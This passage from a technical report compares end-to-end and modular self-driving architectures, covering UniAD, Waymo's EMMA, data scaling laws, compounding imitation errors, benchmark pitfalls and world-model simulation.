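The intermediate tasks helped only when the planner could use their results. When they were separate outputs alongside the planner, they made both numbers worse. This counts against assuming that side tasks, like the auxiliary outputs of Tesla's network, automatically improve driving. But the nuScenes data set that Hu and colleagues used contains only about 5.6 hours of recordings, and a planner trained on Tesla's data may need much less help from such tasks.

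Joint training may not explain the whole fall in collisions from 0.773% to 0.430%. When UniAD is in use, a hand-written step adjusts the planner's path by minimising this cost:

cost of a path = a × squared distance from the planner's path + b × closeness to space forecast as occupied

In a separate comparison, adding this step reduced the collision rate over three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%, but increased the path's distance from the human driver's from 1.76 to 1.81 metres. The step is not part of training. Its benefit comes from an occupancy forecast that ordinary code can use, which supports Waymo's decision to keep readable outputs.

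Hu and colleagues also describe cases in which UniAD failed to detect an object but still planned a reasonable path. This makes the system more robust but weakens the argument for inspection, because an engineer who read only the object list would not understand the plan.

All these figures come from open-loop tests. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that nobody had yet shown UniAD working in a closed loop. *UniTeD* (2026) later listed UniAD with a driving score of 45.8 out of 100 in a closed-loop simulator, against 87.3 for its own model, which also trains perception and planning together. According to *TinyBEV* (2025), UniAD has over 100 million parameters and cannot run in real time even on high-end graphics processors. UniAD's results therefore support joint training as a method, but UniAD was not a system that could drive a car.

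### EMMA: Waymo's single-model prototype

A year before it described its current model, Waymo published research on a design much closer to Tesla's. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) adapted a small version of Gemini into a single model that handled the driving task from camera images to trajectory.

EMMA treats driving as a question about pictures, which it answers in text. It receives images from around the car, a route instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions written as text. In one example, the answer begins "0.83, 0.01", a point 0.83 metres ahead and 0.01 metres to the side. The model generates 25 such pairs for the next five seconds, piece by piece, as a chatbot writes a sentence. Hwang and colleagues used ordinary text for positions instead of special codes so that EMMA could make full use of what Gemini had already learned.

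That knowledge helped EMMA in unusual scenes. It planned to slow down for a squirrel, although nobody had trained it to detect squirrels, and it followed a traffic controller's signal through an intersection.

The measured results were good but need some context:

- On Waymo's planning benchmark, the best version of EMMA had an error of 0.543 metres at five seconds, 13.5% less than Wayformer, an older Waymo model that works from a processed description of the scene. Without extra training on Waymo's internal recordings, which contain 355 times as many hours as the public set, EMMA was worse than Wayformer.
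- On nuScenes, its average error was 0.29 metres. But a simple network that works from the car's own recent motion scored 0.35, so the benchmark leaves little room to show an understanding of traffic. Hwang and colleagues also list UniAD at 0.66 metres, while UniAD's own paper gives 1.03, which suggests that the two papers calculate the error differently.
- Training EMMA on planning, object detection and road layout together improved detection by 5.5% and road layout by 2.4%. Planning improved by 1.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.8%, so there was no clear benefit to the driving itself.

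EMMA could also generate a rationale that named the important objects and gave a general action, such as "Keep speed, then brake". This improved planning by 6.7%. But EMMA did about equally well when it generated the trajectory before the rationale, so the gain seems to come from training on rationales, and the model may not use the rationale to plan its path.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledged EMMA's limits. It could use no more than four frames of video and could not use lidar or radar. It needed more computing power than conventional models, and closed-loop tests would have required simulated camera images, which take a lot of computation to produce. Its object list was also not guaranteed to match its trajectory. In one dangerous failure, EMMA missed a distant oncoming vehicle for one frame while it was planning to move left around a truck.

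The 2025 design addresses most of these problems. The sensor fusion encoder adds lidar and radar, distillation reduces the computing load, and simulations can run on lists of objects. The object list and the trajectory can still disagree, but the validation layer can reject a trajectory that fails its checks.

### Waymo's verdict on single networks

In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had found that purely end-to-end systems could not meet its safety standard at the scale of its service. Dolgov had already called a single model like EMMA easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy.

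Waymo's view is worth taking seriously because it has built both kinds of system and operates a large driverless service. But it published no comparative data with this claim. It did not say which single networks it had tested, how large they were, whether they could use lidar, or how far they fell short. If they resembled EMMA, their missing sensors and short memory could explain much of the result. It is also unclear whether Waymo tried a single network with its validation layer attached. If that combination met the safety bar, the case for dividing the driving model would be weaker, though the case for a separate checker would remain.

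The claim also suits Waymo commercially. Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants regulators and the industry to adopt would favour its head start of more than 15 years. The claim may still be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

Waymo is also moving towards fewer components. It now describes its old collection of specialised models as "modular spaghetti" and wants data, not "brittle human priors", to determine what matters in a scene. Tesla's Elluswamy makes a similar argument.

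### Are the designs converging?

Understanding AI argued in December 2025 that the two camps exaggerate their differences. Waymo's model is a large learned system trained end to end, and without the sensor fusion encoder it would look much like Tesla's or Wayve's. Waymo could remove the encoder if it stopped being useful, so the encoder is unlikely to be a major handicap. Understanding AI also expects that as Wayve's product matures, the company will need extra components that are easier to test, if it is not already adding them.

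This argument is convincing about training. Tesla, Wayve and Waymo all use driving errors to train perception, and even Mobileye has added a learned driving policy and a vision-language model. The argument is less convincing about what happens in the car, where two systems could share almost all their training methods and still differ in how they use the objects they detect. Tesla's controls do not depend on the objects its network can list, while Waymo's system outputs objects partly so that software can check the plan before the car acts on it.

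Convergence would also make Waymo's safety record harder to use as evidence. Koopman told Yoshida that a Waymo car with end-to-end AI would be "a completely different vehicle", and that any claim that the old safety data carry over is suspect. Waymo's software changed during the several years its crash statistics cover, so not all of them describe the current design.

Tesla and Wayve, Mobileye and Waymo still disagree on five questions:

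- How much does driving improve with more data? Tesla and Wayve expect a single network to keep improving as they add well-chosen recordings. Mobileye expects rare events to require too much data without intermediate labels, and Waymo puts particular weight on miles driven with nobody at the wheel.
- Which design performs better on the road? Each company points to its own results, but their cars use different sensors and drive in different places.
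- Can engineers find out why a car acted as it did? Mobileye and Waymo rely on readable intermediate results. Tesla treats such outputs as auxiliary.
- Does a learned planner need an independent checker? Waymo calls its checker "non-negotiable", and Mobileye builds written safety formulas into its design. Elluswamy puts more trust in training and testing the network itself, and Wayve has not made clear how its safety sub-system works.
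- What would prove that a car is safe enough to drive alone? Mobileye wants to calculate the failure rate of the whole system from tests of its parts. Waymo combines component tests, simulation and its driverless record. A company with a single network has to rely much more on testing the whole system.

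## Whether more driving data yields steadily better driving

Tesla and Wayve expect driving to keep improving as they train on more recordings. Researchers describe such a trend with a scaling law, a formula in which the error is proportional to the amount of data raised to a negative power:

error = a × data^(−b)

The constant a depends on the task, and the exponent b sets how quickly the error falls. If b is 0.1, ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, a cut of about 21%. Halving the error takes 2^(1 ÷ 0.1) = 2^10, or about 1,000, times the data, and halving it again takes about a million times the original amount. The improvement is steady in the sense that every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same percentage, but each cut requires ten times as much data as the one before.

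Many researchers add a floor, an error that remains however much data the model receives:

error = floor + a × data^(−b)

Some of the error that more data cannot remove may come from differences between good drivers. Two good drivers can choose different moments to pass a double-parked truck, so no network can match every recording. The rest may come from a network that is too small or from inputs that lack relevant information, and engineers can fix both.

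### How quickly the error falls

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several research institutes, describes a structured end-to-end system trained on sets ranging from 10,000 recordings to 4 million, or about 30,000 hours of driving. As the amount of data grew, the average distance between the planned path and the human's fell according to a power law with an exponent of 0.188. At that rate, ten times the data cuts the distance by about 35%, and halving it takes about 40 times as much data.

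NVIDIA's results were less encouraging. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports on a simple single network that used a front camera to plan the car's path for the next three seconds. It was trained on amounts of driving data ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours. The last doubling of the data reduced the error at the end of the path by less than 3%, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. According to the fitted formula, reducing the error by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of data, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000, while even unlimited data would reduce it by only about 7%. These estimates may be optimistic, since an earlier fit to the smaller data sets predicted that 4,793 hours would achieve what actually took 8,192.

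Much of that floor came from the network's size. When NVIDIA roughly doubled the part that processes images, the network needed only about 3,000 hours of driving data to match the smaller one's best result. A company whose gains from added data are shrinking may therefore need a larger model more than it needs additional cars to collect data.

Studies that change only the data can easily miss this. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), also from NVIDIA, reports an error of 0.880 metres with 500,000 video segments and 0.874 metres with 2 million, a reduction of less than 1% for four times the data. But the team kept the model and the number of training steps fixed, so the model saw each segment less often when there were more of them. *MindVLA-U1* (2026) argues that a clean scaling law for vision-language-action models would require changing the model, the data, the part that outputs actions, the training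 schedule and the evaluation together.

Waymo came closest to doing so. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters on up to 447,000 hours of driving. With ten times the computation, it was best to make the model about 4.3 times as large and use about 2.8 times as many training examples. The best models were also about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation, which makes them easier to run on a car's computer. The training error followed a power law in computation, though the curve fitted better with a floor below which the error would not fall.

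These models received a list of road users, the road layout and the traffic lights instead of images. Waymo therefore obtained this result with a separate planner and a human-defined interface, so a company doesn't need a single network to benefit from more data. But Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limited description of the scene contributed to the floor. If they are right, a planner that receives learned vectors or images might keep improving for longer.

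### Whether the car drives better

The errors above come from open-loop tests. Closed-loop tests gave mixed results.

NVIDIA's network drove two simulated highway scenarios with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in lane. The average distance it drove before leaving the drivable area increased until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre. Neither a larger planner nor altering the training images to look more like the simulator's helped. This is very poor driving on an easy road, so the result is weak evidence of how a competent system would respond to more data. It does show that a network can match human recordings more closely without driving any further.

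Zheng and colleagues tested their system in 100 closed-loop scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Its scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising with more data. Safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar slowdown for a planner that learned by imitation from Waymo's public data. The planner's closed-loop results levelled off at around 20,000 nine-second scenes.

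Waymo's closed-loop results were better. The number of failed 30-second simulations kept falling as Baniodeh and colleagues increased the training computation, though they caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a power law. They counted a simulation as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. A model could therefore improve its score by matching the human's progress more closely, without becoming any safer.

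A study by Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026), offers a partial explanation for the different results. It compared two planners in CARLA, a driving simulator. One outputs a single best estimate, while the other, a diffusion planner, refines random noise into one of several plausible plans. The single-estimate planner improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes, but the diffusion planner gained about as much from each doubling of the training data, up to the largest set.

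The reason may be the averaging problem from the double-parked truck example, since more recordings only make a single-estimate planner calculate the unsafe midpoint more precisely. NVIDIA's network output a single path, whereas Waymo sampled 128 candidate paths and chose one. But Zheng and colleagues' planner also generated several paths, and its safety score still improved more slowly as data was added, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation. The CARLA recordings also came from a rule-based program with complete information about the scene, which may be easier to imitate than thousands of different people.

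### Rare events and the choice of data

Waymo and NVIDIA do not report separate results for rare dangerous events. The best evidence on uncommon situations comes from Zheng and colleagues, who picked two types of lane change and merge that their system handled badly. They kept the training set at 2 million recordings but increased the number that showed these manoeuvres. Doubling that number reduced the error on them by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling it reduced the error by 22.8% to 32.9%.

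The general scaling law predicts a reduction of about 12% from doubling all the data and 23% from quadrupling it. A few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen recordings therefore helped with these manoeuvres about as much as millions of extra ordinary ones would be expected to. This strongly supports selecting data carefully, although the tests were open-loop and manoeuvres such as awkward merges are much more common than emergencies such as a child running out from behind a bus.

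Some skills also appeared only with more data. After Holtz and colleagues added about 8,000 scenarios, their diffusion planner's success rate rose from 55% to 73%, and it learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. It still ran a red light in 19% of its failed runs. Jeon and colleagues found that in near-collisions, planners recognised too late where the dangerous vehicle was heading. With more data, the planners had mainly learned to ignore irrelevant distant vehicles, which improves average performance but doesn't necessarily prevent crashes.

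### What a large fleet can collect

Suppose a car meets a certain hazard once in ten million miles. A fleet of a million cars that each drive 30 miles a day covers 30 million miles a day, so it meets the hazard about three times a day. A fleet that drives four million miles a week meets it about once every two and a half weeks. The four million figure is an illustration, because Waymo gives its mileage only as "millions of miles a week".

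The larger fleet drives about 52 times as many miles. If the company simply trained on all of them, its system's error would be about a third lower than the smaller fleet's under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.1, and about half as large with an exponent of 0.188. The larger fleet's main advantage is that it encounters the rare hazard three times a day, provided the company can find those recordings.

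Most footage of hazards never leaves the car, because Tesla keeps only a small selection of its fleet's video. Software in the car has to choose what to upload, often before anyone knows which events matter. Suppose it catches one in ten of the hazards and raises a false alarm every 10,000 miles. The million cars would then send back one real example about every three days, along with about 3,000 false alarms a day. If the smaller fleet keeps everything and its engineers can search it later, the larger fleet would collect only about five times as many examples, instead of about 52 times as many.

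Some hazards may not trigger an upload. If a child waits behind a van and never steps out, the driver does not brake, and the software's planned action does not differ from the driver's. Engineers can write a trigger for children near vans, but only if they have already thought of that hazard.

The human's action may also be a poor example to copy. A driver who swerves around a fallen motorcyclist may have been looking at a phone, and may have avoided a second crash only because the next lane was empty. If the software was driving, the recording shows its mistake and then a startled supervisor's reaction. Engineers can still use such recordings to label the motorcyclist for the perception system and to rebuild the scene in a simulator to find a better response.

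A company with a small fleet can also collect training data from the cars around its own. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users, then tested how well they predicted the self-driving car's own path. Ten miles of observed driving improved the predictions as much as two to three miles of recordings from the car itself. All the observations came from Waymo's sensors on the roads where it drives, so observed miles may help less elsewhere. Companies with few cars need this method more than Tesla does, though Tesla can use it too.

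### Supervised and driverless miles

Waymo argues that the number of miles matters less than who is responsible for the driving. It says there is "no substitute" for driverless miles, because they reveal situations that humans or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

The double-parked truck shows how this could happen. If a Level 2 car pulls out too early, its driver brakes, so the recording doesn't show whether the software would have given way to the oncoming driver. A driverless car has to finish the manoeuvre, including any standoff. Supervised cars also cannot record how people react to seeing nobody at the wheel, which may change their behaviour.

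Waymo has not published a comparison of systems that learned from equal numbers of supervised and driverless miles. Its scaling study used only miles that safety drivers drove manually, a choice Baniodeh and colleagues describe as a quality measure. This is consistent with Waymo's claim, because a company can use good human driving to teach the basics and driverless operation to find the mistakes that remain. But the choice suggests that driverless miles matter more for testing and correcting a system than for teaching it to drive. A company can't collect driverless miles safely until its system is good enough to drive alone.

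Supervised miles can provide some of the same information. After a takeover, engineers can simulate what the software would have done next, although the result depends on how realistically the simulated oncoming driver reacts. For very rare hazards, Waymo's smaller mileage is a serious limit. At four million miles a week, its cars would encounter the hazard that occurs once every ten million miles only about 21 times a year, while the million-car fleet would encounter it about 1,100 times.

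### Simulation as a substitute for road data

Waymo makes up for some of this with tens of billions of simulated miles. Simulation can replace road data by generating new recordings of rare events or by letting a driving policy learn from its own mistakes.

Liu and colleagues took the first approach. They trained a video generator for about four days on 32 graphics processors and used its output to improve driving models. They tested those models on 53 rare events, which a fleet might need years to record. But the generator also learns from recordings, and it has diminishing returns too. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fits the formula with a floor to models that generate driving video. A lower error means that the generator matches recorded video better, which may or may not help a car that trains on its output.

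Reinforcement learning reduces the need for human examples. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, a policy that learned this way from 10,000 scenes collided much less often than the imitation policies, even those trained on more data. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, 2026) argue that collecting more recordings will not stop small errors from compounding in imitation learning. They trained a teacher by self-play in a simple world of boxes, where it knew the exact position of every vehicle. A second network learned to copy the teacher from rendered images, and the team then adapted that network to real images.

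On HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark with realistic images, this planner scored 38.5 on average, against 35.7 for the same design trained on human paths. But on the scenes labelled "extreme", where a substitute for human examples would be most useful, it scored only 21.6, against 32.5. Rowe and colleagues also found that performance rose with the amount of simulated self-play training.

The carmaker Xiaomi used a similar method with more realistic starting points. Its software turned real recordings into up to 196,608 simulated worlds running at once, in which a teacher model learned to drive by trial and error. A camera-only planner then learned from the teacher's paths. In *DriveZero* (2026), Xiaomi reports that the planner scored 95.3 on the NAVSIM benchmark, slightly above the human driver's 94.8. But the part of the planner that ranks candidate paths was trained on the same kind of score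 the benchmark uses, so the result does not show that the planner drives more safely than a person.

Xiaomi still needed road data to build its simulated worlds and to train its camera system to recognise real streets. Its engineers also had to write the reward function. A simulator can create thousands of dangerous encounters with cars that cut in or brake suddenly, but it will not produce a mattress falling from a lorry unless somebody adds one or it uses a generator trained on video of such events. A large fleet is therefore most useful to a company that trains in simulation for discovering hazards its engineers have not thought of.

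## What simulator and benchmark comparisons show

In NVIDIA's highway test, a network matched human recordings more and more closely but didn't drive any further. Such a network learns from situations that human drivers got into, but its own actions determine the situations it faces when it drives. A network that copies people well may therefore still drive badly, and many published comparisons between driving systems are unreliable for the same reason.

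### How small errors add up

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell calculated how badly an imitator's small errors can compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*:

extra cost ≤ T² × ε

T is the number of decisions in the drive. The error rate ε is the chance that the network's action differs from the human's, measured in situations the human reached. Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every step the car spends off the road. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the extra penalty can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the extra penalty would be at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

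T appears twice because the network has about a one-in-ten chance of making a mistake during the 100 steps, and one mistake can spoil up to 100 steps. At ten decisions a second, this drive lasts ten seconds. Doubling its length quadruples the limit, from 10 to 40.

This is a worst case, and a car that can return to its lane does better. If no mistake ever adds more than 5 to the total, the limit falls to 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5. But this lower limit holds only if the error rate stays at 0.001 in the situations the network itself gets into, and ordinary imitation learning does nothing to ensure that.

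The formula applies to any planner that learns by imitation, whether its input is pixels or a list of objects, so a modular pipeline with such a planner has the same weakness as a single network.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record an expert and train a first policy to copy the recordings.
2. Let that policy drive, and record the situations it reaches.
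3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again, and repeat from step 2.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the plain imitator had no example of how to get away from one and often got stuck.

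Pomerleau's shifted images served the same purpose for ALVINN, but software calculated the corrections. Using DAgger on a public road would mean letting a half-trained policy steer into dangerous situations. A supervised fleet is a safer way to do something similar, because a human takes over when the network makes a mistake. But the human corrects the network only when taking over, whereas DAgger's expert labels every situation.

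### Causal confusion

Copying can also fail because the network links an action to the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical camera that records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network may not brake for a pedestrian. An identical network trained with the dashboard hidden has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

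The example is hypothetical, but de Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network received the car's past positions and an otherwise identical one did not. The network with the history predicted held-out human driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove about half as far, needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely between runs, but the network with the history did worse on all the driving measures.

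To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden. They then let it drive with different subsets and favour those that earn the highest reward. Ten inputs already give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and a camera image has no ready-made list of inputs to hide. The method also needs either driving trials or an expert to question, because no one can tell from recordings alone that the brake light is irrelevant.

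### How open-loop tests misled researchers

Many researchers nevertheless compared end-to-end systems on recordings, usually from the nuScenes data set. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues at Baidu, 2023) tested how well a model could do on this data set without camera or lidar data. The model received only 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

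The path planned by Zhai and colleagues' model was 0.29 metres from the human's on average. VAD, a structured end-to-end system that uses cameras, averaged 0.37 metres, and UniAD averaged 1.03. VAD had a slightly lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, a difference of only two or three of the 4,819 test samples. Zhai and colleagues describe their own model as an "impractical toy", and it would drive into a double-parked truck.

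The command also revealed part of the answer. The software set it to "turn left" if the human driver moved more than 2 metres to the left during the next three seconds, the same period the model had to predict.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined the problem further in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They calculated the scores for all the systems in the same way and added a measure of how often the planned path hit a kerb:

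| Model | Distance from human path | Collisions | Kerb hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network with no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, with the car's own motion as an input | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD, without it | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

The car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, so its current motion usually predicts its next few seconds. When Li and colleagues replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, its perception failed completely but its planning scores hardly changed. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, it planned highly unrealistic paths. VAD had come to rely on the car's own motion to plan.

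Only the kerb measure shows a clear benefit from UniAD's cameras. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) therefore defends open-loop tests as quick to run and attributes their weaknesses to the choice of test data and metrics. The kerb measure shows that better metrics help, but open-loop tests cannot measure how a system recovers from its own errors, because the recorded car always follows the human driver's path.

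### PDM-Closed and nuPlan

The nuPlan benchmark made a larger closed-loop comparison possible in 2023. It turns 1,300 hours of recorded driving into 15-second simulations in which the planner controls the car. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare learned planners with hand-written ones.

Their starting point was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old for following the car ahead:

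acceleration = a × (1 − (speed ÷ target speed)^δ − (safe gap ÷ actual gap)²)

Engineers set the maximum acceleration, a, and δ, which controls how gently the car approaches its target speed. If a is 1 metre per second squared and δ is 4, a car travelling at half its target speed with twice the safe gap ahead accelerates at 1 − 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.69 metres per second squared. If the gap shrinks to the safe gap, the last term rises from 0.25 to 1 and the car slows down.

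PDM-Closed, the planner that Dauner and colleagues built on this rule, works in four steps:

1. It finds the centre line of the lanes along the route and assumes that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction.
2. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions: on the centre line, or 1 metre to either side.
3. It simulates each path for four seconds and scores it for traffic rules, progress and comfort.
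4. It takes the path with the highest score, but brakes hard if even that path leads to a collision within two seconds.

Dauner and colleagues tested the planners on 1,118 scenarios and scored them out of 100. In one closed-loop version, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and in the other, they reacted using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

| Planner | Closed loop, reacting traffic | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Open loop |
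|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| IDM (rules) | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 50 | 86 |

PDM-Open was the best at copying recorded driving but among the worst at driving, while the two rule-based planners drove best despite being the worst at copying. PDM-Open also had the same problem with past motion as the network in Grand Theft Auto. In a version without the lane's centre line, adding two seconds of the car's past motion raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but reduced the score in reacting traffic from 51 to 38.

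PDM-Closed had an advantage because its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's. That does not explain why IDM, which has no scoring function, also beat every learned planner. But the learned planners were trained only to imitate recorded driving, so the result is evidence against plain imitation rather than against learned planning in general.

It is also weak evidence about modular and end-to-end designs, because every planner received perfect information about the road and the surrounding vehicles. This made the comparison fair, but it removed the boundary between perception and planning, where Elluswamy says modular systems lose information.

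The rules did not cope well with unusual scenes either. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), PDM-Closed scored 42 on a set of rare situations, which was still the best result of any planner tested. In ten scenarios that required passing a parked car, it succeeded only in the one with no oncoming traffic. It could not pass a double-parked truck because it can move only 1 metre sideways and the truck required 2.5 metres. It also did worse with jaywalkers than plain IDM, because it did not look far enough ahead.

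### Newer benchmarks and the remaining rules

Learned planners have improved in the three years since PDM-Closed's victory. On NAVSIM, another benchmark based on recordings, Xiaomi's DriveZero planner slightly outscored the human driver. *Lao Siji* (2026) cautions that such near-human scores reflect closed-loop driving "only weakly". Researchers have therefore turned to simulators such as HUGSIM and AlpaSim, which rebuild recorded streets as realistic images and let the system drive through them.

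*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found that planners that generate paths by diffusion or by flow matching, a related technique, still show a large gap between how well they copy recorded driving and how well they drive.

Systems with the same design can also score very differently. UniTeD and UniAD both train perception and planning together, yet their closed-loop scores are more than 40 points apart. A high score for one end-to-end system therefore does not prove that its architecture is better than a modular one.

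These systems still use engineered criteria, but at different stages. PDM-Closed used its scoring rules while driving. In DriveZero, a network learned to apply such rules from benchmark-style scores. The endpoint-constrained method leaves the trained planner unchanged and adds an optimisation step before the controller that adjusts the planner's path so the car can follow it more reliably.

### Kapse's comparison of the two designs

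An October 2026 review by Kapse directly compares modular and end-to-end designs, using published work. Kapse ran no simulations and built no matched pair of systems. He acknowledges that his table of ten systems combines results from incompatible tests. For example, it lists Boss's 2007 victory on a real course, PilotNet's 98% autonomy in New Jersey, and UniAD's error on nuScenes.

The CARLA driving scores of TransFuser, an end-to-end system, and CaRINA, a hybrid, are not comparable because they come from different editions of the CARLA competition. TransFuser scored 61.18 and CaRINA 41.56, but this difference doesn't show that the end-to-end design is better.

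Kapse also proposes a method for choosing a design based on twelve yes-or-no questions, and reports that it gave the right or partly right answer for seven of the ten systems. But the scoring nearly rules out end-to-end designs. A modular design can score up to seven points and a hybrid up to six, while end-to-end imitation learning and end-to-end reinforcement learning can score only one each. The method never chose an end-to-end design, although six of the ten systems were end-to-end. All four exact matches were modular or hybrid systems.

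In a fair test, both designs would have the same sensors, training data and computing power, and would run through the same closed-loop scenes with real perception errors. Either both or neither would have a safety checker, since a checker could account for much of the difference in collisions.

### comma.ai's training in a world model

The American company comma.ai makes openpilot, driver-assistance software that runs on a device owners add to ordinary cars. It has tried to close the gap between how well its network copies recorded driving and how well it drives. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's use of on-policy training, in which the network learns from situations that its own actions lead to, rather than only from recordings of someone else's driving, as in off-policy training.

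The company's release post *openpilot 0.11* describes a later version. comma.ai first trains a world model with 2 billion parameters on about 42,000 hours of customers' driving. The world model receives two seconds of a recording. The driving policy then chooses how to steer and accelerate, the world model generates the next image, and these two steps repeat at five images a second for up to seven seconds.

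The policy also needs target actions to learn from, which the world model provides. The world model receives one second of video from later in the recording, which indicates where the human driver ended up. At each step it outputs actions, and the policy trains to match them. If the policy has drifted to the right, for example, these actions can steer it back. The world model therefore replaces the expert in DAgger, and no person has to label anything. comma.ai also adds steering errors and delays to the simulated drives so that the policy learns to handle imperfect cars.

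In Goff and colleagues' simulator tests, a network trained off-policy passed 5 of 24 trials, while one trained on-policy passed all 24. The difference is far too large to be luck, and is good evidence that the training method can matter more than how well a network copies human driving. They also report that 500 people used the system on the road. This shows that the policy works outside the simulator, but it doesn't measure safety, because the drivers supervised the car and could choose when to switch the system on.

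The task was also limited. *Lao Siji* started from a production openpilot model that could stay in its lane and follow another car but could not turn at intersections. Before further training, steering failures in simulation were 2.5 to 3.8 times as common as front collisions. The researchers therefore used closed-loop training only to correct the model's path sideways and left its speed control unchanged.

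comma.ai's method does not settle which architecture is better, since a modular system's planner can also train on its own simulated driving, and more cheaply. comma.ai's world model generates 12.2 images a second on one graphics processor, so an hour of simulated driving takes about 25 minutes. A billion hours, the scale that Mobileye claims for its simulations with lists of objects, would take about 410 million processor-hours.

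### The Waymo World Model

Waymo uses generated scenes to test a system that already drives without a human. Waymo (2026) explains that its World Model builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to driving and trained it to output lidar data as well as camera images. Because of Genie 3's broad training, the World Model can generate a scene with an elephant in the road even if no Waymo car has recorded one.

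Engineers can control a scene by changing the car's own actions, rearranging the road and its users, or describing the weather and time of day in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there.

The first kind of control allows counterfactual tests, which replay an event with a different decision. If a Waymo car waited behind the double-parked truck, engineers could simulate pulling out and check whether it would have been safe. Older simulators that reconstruct a scene from recorded images fail when the car moves too far from its original route, because the cameras never captured the views from there. The World Model generates plausible versions of those missing views.

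These scenes look plausible but may not be accurate. Waymo published videos of them but no figures for how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar, or how often simulated results agree with what happens on the road. The elephant scene can help test whether the software reacts sensibly to something strange, but it is much weaker evidence of how early the real sensors would detect an elephant.

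### What simulators still get wrong

Other road users are the hardest part to simulate. In nuPlan, Dauner and colleagues also scored the human driver's recorded path. It got 94 when the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements but only 80 when the traffic reacted using IDM. The path was identical in both tests, so the 14-point difference came entirely from the simulated traffic. PDM-Closed's 92 in reacting traffic therefore doesn't show that it drove better than a person. But replayed traffic can't react at all, so the oncoming car near the double-parked truck would never slow down to let anyone through.

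Driving policies can also learn to exploit flaws in simulated images, as comma.ai found with its older, hand-coded simulator, which shifted recorded images to imitate a change of position. That simulator could also represent only small changes in speed, so the policies did not reliably choose a sensible speed on highways. comma.ai expects a policy not to exploit image flaws as long as it is smaller than the world model that generates the images. But size alone seems a poor safeguard, since even a small network can learn to respond to a simple flaw such as a flicker.

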